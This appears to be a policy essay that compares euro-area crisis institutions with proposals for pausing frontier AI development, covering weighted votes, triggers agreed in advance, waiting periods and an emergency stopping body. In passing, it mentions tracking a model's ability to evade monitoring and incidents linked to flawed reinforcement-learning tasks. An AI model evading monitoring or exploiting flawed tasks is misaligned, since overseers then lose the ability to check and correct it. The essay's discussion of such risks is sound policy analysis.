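The main disagreement about pausing AI also stems from a dispute over the default. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants development to continue more slowly. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China during the pause (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). But he would not give China a veto over restarting. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

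### Weighted votes and absent members

Developers could weight their votes by size, as the ESM does. Suppose the five have 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the computing power used to train the most capable models. Each of the three largest could still block a pause alone under an 85% rule like the ESM's, but not under a 60% rule.

Weighting votes by computing power would let a developer gain influence by building more data centres, which is the race the agreement is meant to slow. It would also give the most votes to the companies with the most to lose from a pause. If each developer had one vote instead, the four trailing developers could stop the leader whenever it suited them. Capping the largest member's votes, as Intelsat did, is one compromise, although Intelsat's members wanted the same satellites to work and had less reason to hold one another back.

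The euro area case provides little support for weighted voting. An 85% rule would have preserved Germany's veto and hardly shortened the main delays, and governments seem never to have used the ESM's emergency vote. An ESM majority can lend a member's money over its objection only because the member has already paid it in or promised it. A majority of AI developers would need similar control over an outvoted company's computers before the vote. Evaluators working inside the company could report whether it had complied, but could not enforce the decision.

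Agreements that can take effect before everyone has ratified them have a better record than those that cannot. The rules that let the ESM and the separate budget treaty start early saved little time, but they took away the bargaining power of small countries that might have held out. By contrast, the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and it was still not in force a quarter of a century later.

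A country that stayed out of the ESM would have done the others little harm, whereas an AI developer outside a pause can overtake those inside it. A developer that starts six months behind and keeps up its pace would catch up after six months and be six months ahead after a year. The lead over the strongest outsider therefore limits how long a partial pause can safely last. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is far shorter. If he is right, a partial agreement can allow time for negotiations but cannot replace them. The euro case cannot test this, because no rival stood to take the lead while the governments argued.

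### Triggers agreed in advance

Developers might find it easier to agree on a limit before they know whom it will stop. They would then not need to vote during an emergency. Pachocki's limits would work this way, using a number called pretraining loss.

A model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and is rewarded for success. Kaplan considers the loss a good research tool but has three objections to basing a limit on it. The figures below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article.

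The loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored higher (149 to 137). A developer could also change its training method to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. His last objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

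Kaplan would also track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to cheat than one, but they can give conflicting results. Somebody then has to decide which matters most, which again raises the question of who votes.

The EU's experience with numerical limits is discouraging. Greece supplied deficit figures that proved far too low, and the Commission recommended no fines for Spain and Portugal, although fines were supposed to be almost automatic. A limit is weak if the party it restrains supplies the figures, or if the official who enforces it needs that party's cooperation. Technical measurements by independent inspectors might work better, but the euro evidence does not cover them.

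Amodei's waiting period is a simpler trigger. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Nobody would have to vote, though a qualified agency could extend the wait. Lifland likes the idea but doubts that 90 days is enough. His group estimates that a wait this long would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait. If that continued, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. All these estimated delays are the middle of wide ranges.

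### A body that can act first

In the euro area, the rescue fund's 17 governments reached agreement slowly, while the ECB's promise moved markets within days. This contrast is the best evidence from the euro case for giving a separate body emergency powers in advance. For AI, such a body might have five members with fixed terms, who could stop a training run for 30 days by majority vote. The stop would then lapse unless governments extended it. Fixed terms would protect the members from pressure, as they protected the ECB's governors.

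A time limit would also partly address the objection that unelected officials should not make such decisions. Germany's constitutional court suspended the Bundestag's nine-member committee because the committee's decisions might have been impossible to reverse. A 30-day stop ends automatically, although a company may not recover the customers or the lead it loses in that time.

If the government can block a model, Amodei wants it to follow a well-defined procedure, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because the science of assessing AI risk is too young to settle them. He still prefers the government's judgement to the companies'.

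The ECB is a useful model for an AI body, but its response had weaknesses. It took 28 months to offer unlimited bond purchases, perhaps because it hoped governments would act first. An AI body might also wait for companies to solve a problem themselves, especially if it depended on them for information. The ECB's eventual offer still left every government a veto.

Governments gave the ECB its powers in the 1990s, when they created the euro and before anyone knew which countries would need help. Rival states have given no comparable body power over AI. Amodei mentions a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common incident reporting and a mechanism to fit national and international standards together. Governments can use a hotline to warn each other of an accident, but it gives nobody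 the power to stop a training run. The euro area is a group of allies with a common currency, so it provides no evidence on whether competing states would accept such a power.

### Easier to stop than to restart

The five developers could also make a pause easier to start than to extend, for example by requiring two votes to begin a 30-day pause and three to extend it. If two of the five always vote to carry on, requiring three votes to pause means missing a real danger 27% of the time, because the other three must all recognise it. Requiring only two votes lowers this to 3%. A pause caused by a false alarm would then last one month instead of three.

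Two trailing developers could abuse the agreement by requesting a pause every time the leader was about to train a better model. The agreement could discourage this by making each pause also apply to the developers that requested it, and by allowing each developer only one request a year. The yearly limit would also prevent an honest developer from requesting a second pause if it found another danger that year.

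A stricter version would keep the pause in place until four of the five voted to end it. This is safer if nobody understands the danger after 30 days, but any two developers could demand concessions before letting the others resume. OpenAI has asked for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". Developers would also need to agree on when it could resume and who would have to consent.

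The ESM's emergency reserve follows a similar rule and is easier to fill than to empty. Governments seem never to have used the reserve, so it provides no evidence of how members would behave.
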